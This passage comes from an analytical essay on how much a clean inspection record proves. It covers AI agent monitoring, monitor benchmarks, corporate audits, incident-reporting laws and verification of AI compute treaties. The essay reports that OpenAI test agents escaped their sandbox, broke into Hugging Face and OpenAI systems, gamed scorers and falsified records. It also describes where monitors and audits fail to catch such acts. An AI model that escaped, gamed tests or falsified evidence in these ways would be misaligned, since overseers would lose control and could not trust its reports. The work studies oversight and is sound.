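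| Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring, 19 July | 19 July | By 26 August |

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July. The Record's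 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says the case is likely to raise questions about disclosure standards.

There was no public report of any of this before 16 July, but people inside OpenAI had by then been seeing signs for seven weeks. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff on call traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents and advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

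Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says that in early July the leaders who handle incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. So in May and June OpenAI inspected its agents and found breaches, but the findings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. Detection also failed in the later break-in, since eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to them.

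METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, at most about 3.5% took part, and a reviewer who read 20 randomly chosen records would have had at least a roughly 50% chance of seeing nothing of the attack.

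METR's investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records. Each record was so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Outside investigators who need a developer's invitation also have some reason to report gently. METR says that worry about discouraging such invitations affected its decisions about editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

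OpenAI's case is unusually well documented, but other developers have had similar ones. METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and METR wants companies to log such cases systematically. At present, a company may have few known incidents because its agents behave well or because few people read what they do.

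### How often automated monitors miss violations

AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other AI models to monitor them. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors. Their test set pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with an acceptable response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes harmful answers, insecure code, wrong answers given to agree with a hint, and ways of passing a test without solving the problem.

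The next table shows the overall results for four of the monitors. One version required only a verdict on whether there was misbehaviour, and the other also required quoted evidence. The likelihood ratio for a verdict of "no misbehaviour" is the miss rate divided by the share of acceptable responses that the monitor passes.

| Monitor | Verdict only: misses / false alarms | Likelihood ratio | With evidence: misses / false alarms | Likelihood ratio |
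|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 0.53 | 25% / 50% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 0.29 | 13% / 53% | 0.28 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 0.23 | 7% / 58% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 0.49 | 20% / 36% | 0.31 |

An analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance that a response contains misbehaviour should lower that to 18% after the weakest of these verdicts and to 7% after the strongest. She can't apply the likelihood ratio a second time by rerunning the same monitor, because it will probably make the same mistake.

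Gemini-2.5-Flash with evidence gives the strongest verdict but also creates the most review work. If one response in 1,000 is bad, it will probably flag that one along with about 580 acceptable ones, so somebody has to read about 581 responses to find one violation. Staff who can't keep up may start to dismiss alarms, which makes a violation less likely to be reported even when the monitor flags it. Across all 22 models, those that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms.

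These figures probably overstate the errors of the best monitors in use by late 2026. Yang and colleagues focused on cheap models, because monitoring is expensive, and the four in the table are older and weaker than the leading systems. Half of the test set is misbehaviour, much of it prompted by planted cues, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

The averages also combine very different miss rates for different types of violation. When asked only for a verdict, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety and permission violations but 33% of the wrong answers that followed a hint. A lack of reports from DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence against safety and permission violations, but much weaker evidence against wrong answers of this kind.

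Training a monitor can increase this gap. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate for insecure code fell from 15% to 0.3%, and its false alarm rate fell from 40% to 3%. For programs that game their tests, its miss rate rose from 43% to 90%. However, a clean verdict was weak evidence against gaming even before the training, because the untrained monitor also raised false alarms on 47% of honest programs. The likelihood ratio of a clean verdict was 0.81 before training and 0.91 after. The trained monitor is more misleading in practice because it rarely raises any alarm, and a developer could mistake the lack of alarms for good behaviour.

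Dhodapkar and Pishori tested monitors on whole sequences of actions, where the violation may lie in the combination of actions. They ran an agent based on the model Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and computing tasks and kept 72 of the runs for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
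| Keyword rules | 17 of 38 | 19 of 34 | 1.25 |
| AI judge that sees one step at a time | 20 of 38 | 13 of 34 | 0.77 |
| AI judge that also sees the last three steps | 22 of 38 | 16 of 34 | 0.80 |
| Monitor that tracks accumulated risk | 36 of 38 | 4 of 34 | 0.06 |

The keyword rules flagged safe runs more often than violating ones, so the absence of a flag was slight evidence of a violation, although the test was so small that this could be chance. The last monitor, Dhodapkar and Pishori's own, records the most sensitive data the agent has seen and the most powerful tool it has used, then estimates the chance of a violation in the next few steps.

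The monitor's result of 36 out of 38 is much weaker evidence of success than it appears, because largely the same rules also decided which runs counted as violations. The result therefore partly measures how consistent the rules are with each other. They check tools and files, but they cannot check whether the agent removed the personal details from an email before sending it. If it did, the run could still count as a violation, and an AI judge that correctly approved the email would be marked as having missed one.

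The violation rate varied between tasks as much as the monitors did. Under these rules, all 100 runs on research and communication tasks contained a violation, but only 2 of 67 runs on fixing code did. A developer who tested an agent mainly on code would have an almost clean record, but that record would be no reason to trust the agent with email.

### Behaviour that no monitor was told to look for

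All these monitors start from some idea of what a violation looks like. Without one, a monitor can miss a violation, as Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) show in *Hodoscope*. On a test of software repair, some agents had looked up the official solution in the project's version history. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, it described the action as "a routine investigation step". The judge identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

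Their alternative is to search for behaviour that is unusual for a group of agents and let a person decide whether it is wrong. The software splits each agent's record into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out task-specific details. The software places the summaries on a map where similar actions lie close together. It highlights regions where one group, such as the agents based on one model, has many more actions than the others. A reviewer reads a few examples from each highlighted region.

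The method uncovered a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the testers have removed. The original code was still in the version history, and agents based on the model MiniMax-M2.5 were copying it. After the organisers fixed the flaw, that model's score fell from 50% to 19%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 percentage points each. The earlier scores had all been recorded with no sign that they were wrong.

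Zhong and colleagues also measured how much reading the search saves. In three collections with more than 63,000 actions in total, a reviewer who followed the suggested order reached the first confirmed violation after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 with random sampling.

Those three collections all contained violations that the researchers could define in advance, so the results show how quickly the search finds violations that are present. They don't give a miss rate, and Zhong and colleagues deliberately don't treat the tool as a detector with one. A reviewer who finds nothing therefore has no value of D to put in the formula. The search also depends on contrast between groups, so no group would have stood out if every model had copied the old code equally often.

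### Small tests, and tests that the system recognises

Developers and government bodies also inspect systems before release by giving them tasks and counting violations. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have seen nothing 18% of the time:

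(1 − 10/122)^20 = 0.18.

The 95% confidence interval for a violation rate of 10 out of 122 is about 4% to 14%, so the chance that a 20-run test shows no violations could be anywhere between 4% and 40%. A test with that result rules out only violation rates above about 14%.

The test that produced the 8% gave the system internet access and switched off the classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The 8% is therefore not the rate at which the system would misbehave in ordinary use. Test conditions can greatly change how often a system misbehaves. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products.

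If the same factor applied to the British result, which nobody has shown, the rate would be 0.08%. A 20-run test would then find no violations 98% of the time. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,700 runs without a violation to exclude a rate that high, even with a monitor that missed nothing. At that rate, a million runs in ordinary use would include about 800 violations.

A clean test is weaker evidence if the system can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a system commits violations in 8% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of the runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10 out of 20 test runs, there is a 43% chance that all 20 will be clean. If it recognises 18, the chance rises to 85%. If it recognises every test, the test is like the blind detector in the second section, and further runs add no evidence. Recognition can also increase the number of violations,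 since a system may break rules in a test because it believes that nothing there is real. Testers would then count violations that would never happen in use.

The ExploitGym agents knew that a program would score them. METR reports that they expected it to read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had built no such check. In the ticket game, passengers who overestimate the inspection rate pay their fares. But these agents mostly had tasks they couldn't solve honestly, so disqualification would have left them no worse off. Expecting a strict check did not deter them, and many put their effort into altering the evidence.

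METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no falsification attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be right, because an intact log can still mislead a reader if an agent has made one action look like another. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than a monitor's miss rate on honest transcripts would suggest.

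### Training a solver and its auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues bring inspection into training itself, with the solver and auditor described in the third section. In the equilibrium of their basic game, the share of bad answers is

**(A + F)/(C + F)**

where the auditor gains C for catching a bad answer, pays A for each audit and loses a further F for a false alarm. In the earlier example, where C was 1, A was 0.1 and F was 0.2, the trainer would have to raise C to about 30 to bring the share down from a quarter to 1%. An auditor that hardly ever finds anything needs a very large reward to keep looking. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a system can look safe precisely when its auditor has less reason to check.

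In the main experiment, the solver receives a programming problem and either writes code or abstains. The auditor reads the code and either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the code pass. Both models train for 80 rounds. After each round, a controlling program measures the results on other problems and picks the next set of rewards from eight options, favouring those that have worked well while still trying the rest.

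Wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29% of all responses. They stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards and at 62% when only the solver was trained. The solver gave wrong solutions to 57% of 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward for correctness.

Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench the solver was more reliable when it answered, but it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with the fixed reward. In another trial, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a solver without an auditor for abstaining, and it abstained on nearly every problem. Such a solver almost never gives a wrong answer, just as an inspectee with nothing to do almost never commits a violation. Reports therefore have to give the number of attempts beside the number of violations.

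The researchers ran each version of the main experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. They could count the bugs that the auditor missed by running every program against a set of tests. A developer who monitors an agent's emails or research has no comparable way to check what the monitoring missed.

### Violations that monitoring caught

The incidents of 2026 are also evidence that monitoring can work. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert one day after agents began to take over the internal server in June, and on the same day as the escalation of 19 July. Hugging Face caught and contained an attack by someone it couldn't identify. Several of the known violations came to light within days, whereas Iraq's enrichment programme came to light only as a result of a war.

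AI systems also leave better evidence than most human violators. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI found that the agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. It saw little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of earlier runs and found that cheating and probing of the surroundings had increased while the models involved were being trained. OpenAI had this evidence on file before July. With such records, a developer can go back and inspect periods that nobody inspected at the time, which no treaty inspector can do for an unvisited site.

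OpenAI also tested the automatic reviewer from its commercial products, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run from the incident that OpenAI tested. This is encouraging, because blocking only some of the steps may stop an attack that needs all of them. But OpenAI chose those runs knowing that they contained an attack, and a reviewer that flagged every action would have passed the same test. To know how strongly an absence of flags in a commercial product suggests that no violation occurred, OpenAI would also need the reviewer's false alarm rate on harmless work and its miss rate on violations very different from the attack on Hugging Face.

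## What would a clean record show under AI audits and AI treaties?

Developers who monitor AI agents become inspectees when an auditor or regulator checks on them, and governments would be inspectees under a treaty that limits AI. Unlike an AI agent in training, a company or a state can study the inspection rules for years, work out what inspectors will miss and plan accordingly.

### Three clean audits

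Auditors usually check only part of what a company does. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example set in Indian data-protection law. A company has 20 controls, meaning safeguards such as limits on who may open customers' files. The auditor checks 8 of them, and a check finds an existing fault with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given fault in one audit is

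8/20 × 0.8 = 32%,

and in three yearly audits it is

1 − (1 − 0.32)^3 = 69%.

A fault that persists through all three audits has a 31% chance of going undetected. An analyst who put the chance of a fault in one control at 30% should lower it to 12% after three clean audits. Even one clean audit is fairly good evidence against widespread neglect, because an auditor would miss all of five faulty controls only 12% of the time.

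The formula assumes that the auditor draws a new random sample each year. If he returns to the same 8 controls, three audits catch a randomly placed fault only 40% of the time, because he never looks at the other 12. If the company also knows which 8 he prefers, it can keep those in order and neglect the rest, where D is zero. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend improving the checks and aiming them at the controls most likely to be faulty, rather than hiring more auditors.

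### Companies that adapt to the audit

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that knows how its auditor works. The company reports a figure about its own conduct every six months for six years. The six-month interval comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. When the auditor checks a report, he learns the true figure and raises a flag if the gap is too large to be chance. For a figure near 50% based on 1,000 cases, that means a gap of more than about 3 percentage points. In most of the simulations, the company exaggerates by 5 percentage points.

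| What the company does | How the auditor works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Checks every third report, on known dates | No flag |
| Exaggerates every report | Same | Caught at the first audit |
| Exaggerates only the reports he won't check | Same | Never caught |
| Exaggerates every report and bases it on 100 cases | Same | Never caught |
| Exaggerates every report and bases it on 100 cases | Also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases | Caught at the first audit |

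The honest company and the one that exaggerates between audits have identical audit records, so the likelihood ratio is 1, even though the second company has filed eight false reports out of twelve. Burnat and Davidson also test an auditor who checks every later report once he has seen a suspicious gap, but a company that is honest on the known audit dates never shows him one, so he never starts the extra checks.

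The company that shrinks its sample doesn't need to know the dates. With only 100 cases, the auditor's margin grows to between 9 and 10 points, so he could check all twelve reports and still accept a 5-point exaggeration every time. A minimum sample size solves this, but it would also flag an honest company that had few cases.

Secret dates work well against a company that exaggerates between audits. Burnat and Davidson tested two strategies for a company that no longer knows the schedule. It either exaggerates every report or guesses the four audit dates and is honest only on those. The auditor caught both in all 30 simulated runs, partly because both strategies involve exaggerating so often. The guesser would escape only if all four guesses were right, which has a 1 in 495 chance. A company that exaggerated just one of its twelve reports would escape four secret audits 67% of the time,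 and one that exaggerated two would escape 42% of the time.

The benchmark also includes honest errors. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of four audits has about a 19% chance of flagging an honest company over the six years. A stricter standard of proof cuts this to 6.5% or less, but the auditor then needs one and a half more reports, on average, to detect a company that calculates its figure in five defensible ways and reports the most flattering one.

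Burnat and Davidson assign no gains or losses to either side, and they invented the data. Their results therefore show what an auditor would see if a company behaved in these ways, but not how many companies do.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, do include gains and losses. They study the legal duty to delete a person's data on request. For an AI company, that can mean removing the data's influence from models it has already trained, and the more thoroughly it does this, the less accurate the models become. The company chooses how much influence to leave, measured by a number ε that is zero if nothing remains. The auditor chooses a number of tests, m, and treats a single failed test as a violation. In the main version of the model,

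**detection probability = 1 − e^(−mε)**

Three clean tests are strong evidence against gross neglect, since a company with ε = 1 would pass all three only 5% of the time. A company with ε = 0.1 would pass all three 74% of the time.

The auditor wants to collect fines but has to pay for tests. If a fine is worth p and a test costs c, her best number of tests is ln(pε/c)/ε, and the company then passes with probability c/(pε). If ε is below c/p, she does best to run no tests. The next table assumes that a fine is worth 100 times the cost of a test.

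| Influence left in the model (ε) | Auditor's best number of tests | Chance that the company passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 35 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 1% |

Once neglect passes a certain level, violations are so easy to detect that the auditor needs fewer tests. In Lin and colleagues' model, the company deletes less thoroughly when people make more deletion requests, and the auditor may then run fewer tests while catching more violations. They note that Chinese regulators have recently reduced audits although deletion requests have grown. This is consistent with the model, but a budget cut would also reduce audits.

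The formula overstates the auditor's ability to detect violations because it assumes that she uses the best test theoretically possible and that repeated tests on one AI model fail independently. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests' errors may be correlated. The law in their theoretical model also lets a company leave a small amount of influence, so a company exactly at that limit complies but can still fail a test.

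Lin and colleagues conclude that an auditor should announce her inspections in advance. In their simulations, announced audits raised the company's payoff by up to 75% over an earlier method and the auditor's by up to 2,549%, which suggests that her payoff under the earlier method was close to zero. This result is compatible with the simulations by Burnat and Davidson, in which a known schedule let the company escape, because the auditors announce different things. Lin and colleagues' auditor says how many tests she will run on a model, which the company can't pass by behaving well on certain days, whereas Burnat and Davidson's auditor reveals which reports he will ignore. An auditor can therefore deter violations by publishing how much she will inspect, while keeping the dates secret.

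### Incidents that companies report themselves

Some laws rely on developers to report their own incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). These include cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, also lists deceptive behaviour by a model and adds that individuals can report risks. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers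 of high-risk systems will have to report theirs to national authorities once those duties apply.

California will publish its first annual summary in 2027, so there is no yearly count from the state to interpret yet. If that count were zero, it would be the product of several factors:

**reports = incidents × chance that the company notices × chance that it considers the incident reportable × chance that it reports**

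Suppose a company notices 60% of its incidents, considers half of those reportable and reports half of the reportable ones. D, the chance that an incident is reported, is then 15%, and the company influences all three of the rates that determine it. If ten such companies had one incident each, there would still be about a 20% chance that the state received no reports.

A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company breaks no reporting rule by not knowing about one. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the count could be zero in a year with several break-ins by AI agents, even if nobody hid anything.

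Whether a company reports a known incident depends on what would happen if it stayed silent. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. Suppose that disclosure would cost a company $20 million in lost business, and that discovery of a concealed incident would cost the same $20 million plus the fine. Concealment would then save $20 million if it succeeded and cost an extra $1 million if it failed, so the chance of discovery would have to reach the deterrence threshold of 20/21, or about 95%, to remove the financial incentive to conceal. If customers responded to the concealment itself by withdrawing another $40 million of business, the threshold would fall to about 33%. The law's whistleblower protections may deter concealment more than its fines do, because they raise the chance of discovery.

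Larger fines would lower this threshold. In an example by Darapaneni and colleagues, a company saves 100 million rupees a year by ignoring India's data-protection law and risks 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. The threshold is then just under 3%.

The California summary will also be anonymous and combine all companies. Ten reports could come from one careful company while nine others filed nothing, and a reader couldn't tell which company had filed them. But readers will be able to compare the total with incidents they already know about. If journalists had documented three incidents that met the legal definition and the state counted none, the zero would show that the reporting system had failed.

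### Looking for undeclared chips

Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. A limit on computation is easier to check than a limit on what a model can do, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. A violator could still train a forbidden model in a declared data centre and lie about it, or use chips inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that hidden chips are the problem most likely to defeat them.

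| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before the tracking began |
| Inspecting declared data centres | Missing chips and unexplained computation | Sites that nobody declared |
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Small, underground or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | Sites that generate their own power |
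| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that many people know about | Violations by small, loyal teams |

Chip tracking is promising because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of them, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. In the worst case, the parties could stop production.

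The chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each.

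The size of a site determines how easily a satellite can find it. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them uses about 10 megawatts and gets rid of the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings of that size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

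Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided that nobody tries to hide the site. The figure depends on a single open study, in which a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and more effort might reveal smaller sites. But like the seismic studies that O'Neill criticised, this one covered only known sites that nobody was trying to hide. If a state tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

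Electricity records have similar limits. A 10-megawatt load that never drops at night stands out, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. The United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Combining electricity records with satellite images would help, since a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a smelter would justify an inspection. A site with its own generator would not appear in the records.

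### How low the limit is

Finding no hidden sites is stronger evidence of compliance under some treaties than under others. Four of the eight proposals limit total training computation, one to 10^24 operations, one to 10^25 and two to 10^27. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to exceed each limit if every chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

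| Chips at the hidden site | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A violator would need close to 100,000 chips to exceed the highest limit within a year. If a satellite search found no site that large, that would be good evidence of compliance, though concealment would weaken it. A violator could exceed the lowest limit in ten months with the chips in one container. Satellites have almost no chance of finding that container, so a clean search would not change an analyst's estimate of the likelihood of compliance.

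Limits on computation probably have to fall over time. As researchers find more efficient training methods, a model with the same dangerous abilities needs less computation and can eventually be trained within a limit that once excluded it. If the computation needed halved every year, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do after three years what had originally taken 80,000. An agency could then have the same instruments and the same spotless record as before, but the record would be weaker evidence that the treaty was preventing the danger it was meant to prevent.

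### Declared sites and the people who work there

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips and install cameras immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the operator also keep a register of what the chips do. Inspectors would rerun some of the listed jobs and check that the chips' unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The method needs to be very accurate. If inspectors account for 99% of the use of a million chips, the remaining 1% equals 10,000 chips running continuously, as many as in the smallest hidden site that satellites can reliably find.

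Scher and Thiergart write that physical access can make up for missing technology, but most of the mechanisms they describe need years of development. For example, a chip could prove its location by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have them cut its power and check that it stays off. This would be reliable, but it would stop legitimate work and so make states less willing to join.

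Large projects also involve many people who might report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it each year, the chance of detection each year would be 76%. With 20 people, it would be about 10%.

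These figures may be far too optimistic for a closed state. If each of the tens of thousands of people in the Soviet biological programme had had a 0.5% chance of exposing it each year, someone would almost certainly have done so within months, yet more than fifteen years passed before Pasechnik defected. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes but say it is unclear how effective they are. They also warn that violators will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

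### Can six methods make up for one another's gaps?

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about combining methods. They describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, and they found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they considered. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or under water.

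If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, and the misses were independent, only 1.6% of violations would escape all six. Violations at undeclared sites would be harder to catch. Older chips that disappeared before the treaty have no built-in locks for inspectors and no attached sensors or data taps, which leaves three layers. Under the same assumptions, those three would miss 12.5% of violations. That figure is optimistic because all three depend largely on people, so a small, loyal team might defeat them together.

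The optimists do not claim that such a system is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. A plausible answer on paper is also much weaker evidence than a skilled opponent's failed attempt at evasion. Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will and access. Koopmanschap and Barten think that existing technology is enough to monitor declared chips, if only by switching them off, and to track new ones, but they are sceptical about finding hidden chips, especially as the limit falls.

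Although their tones differ, the three analyses agree that if inspectors track all new chips, a violator has to rely on chips it hid before the treaty began. Because that hidden stock could not grow, the parties would need one thorough search at the start. Under an early treaty, inspectors would have fewer missing chips to look for and the parties could set a higher limit, so a clean record would be better evidence of compliance. If the treaty were signed after millions more chips had gone untracked, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites and more missing chips.

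Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, whether laws or commercial secrecy would block the inspections, or what would happen after inspectors caught a violator. Any of these difficulties could keep states from detecting or punishing violations, even if the technology worked perfectly.

### Better monitoring and the risk of spying

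States may also refuse monitoring that would work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring can make an AI treaty harder to agree on. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. He assumes both would like early warning of the other's progress. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have no reason to give such warning.

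The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access a state needs to check compliance also exposes the other side's weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies make this problem worse. A missile silo is visible from above and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons in a factory full of trade secrets. AI data centres are large and visible, like silos, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

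Better analysis increases this risk. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with more capable AI. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that how much doubt is acceptable is a political decision, and that domestic opponents of a treaty can always describe some way of cheating that the inspectors might miss. Negotiators then ask for more access to satisfy these opponents, which increases the fear of spying again.

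Better monitoring prevents an agreement only if it reduces what the inspected state will reveal by more than it reduces what the inspector needs. Suppose an inspector needs 100 records a day to verify compliance and the inspected state will provide up to 120, so they can agree. Better software then lets the inspector verify compliance with 50. If the inspected state now fears what the software could extract and will provide only 40, they can't agree. If it will provide 70, they can agree, and on less intrusive terms than before. Daley shows that better monitoring could prevent an agreement in this way, but he doesn't measure how much inspectors need or how much states will reveal.

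Cryptography might help, because it can let an operator prove that a data centre stayed under a limit without revealing what it computed. Daley wants negotiators to require that the inspected state can check exactly what information leaves the building. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown the approach would work against a hostile government. He also proposes that the two countries test monitoring systems together before negotiating. The scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban's monitoring system did this for two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

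If Daley is right, negotiators may reach agreement by weakening the inspections until no party fears them. The treaty would then exist because its inspections were unlikely to detect violations, and its record would probably be clean for the same reason.

Even strong monitoring can detect a violation too late. Daley points out that the other side gets no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the owner has trained and copied the model. A site with 100,000 chips could pass the 10^25 limit in three days, so monthly inspections might find every chip idle in June and July even though a forbidden model was trained in between. Daley therefore wants continuous reporting from data centres during training and a procedure for challenging suspicious activity quickly enough to stop it.

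## How can an inspector make a clean record count as evidence?

An inspector who reports no violations for a year may have checked carefully while everybody complied, or may not have checked at all. It gets harder to tell which as inspectees comply more, because there are fewer real violations for a careful inspector to find.

In the ticket game, an operator whose passengers all paid would have stopped checking. Paying an inspector doesn't by itself solve this problem. On a fixed wage, he earns as much by idling as by working. If he gets a bonus for each reported violation, he can invent violations, and if he gets one for each clean report, he can file clean reports without inspecting anything.

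### Taking money from the till

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows how an employer can motivate such an inspector by occasionally arranging a violation herself. In the example from Rahman's 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant but has no time to count the till, so she employs Bob to compare the cash in it with the night's bills. On some nights she secretly takes money from the till and pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On all other nights she pays him only if he reports that the till is right. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting.

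Suppose Bob would need a payment of 1 to make up for the effort of counting, and Ann takes money on a randomly chosen 5% of nights. Under Rahman's formula, she pays him 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for a correct report that the till is right, and 1/0.05, or 20, for a correct report of a mismatch.

| What Bob does | Average pay | Cost of effort | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports the truth | 2 | 1 | 1 |
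| Never counts, always reports that the till is right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never counts, always reports a mismatch | 1 | 0 | 1 |

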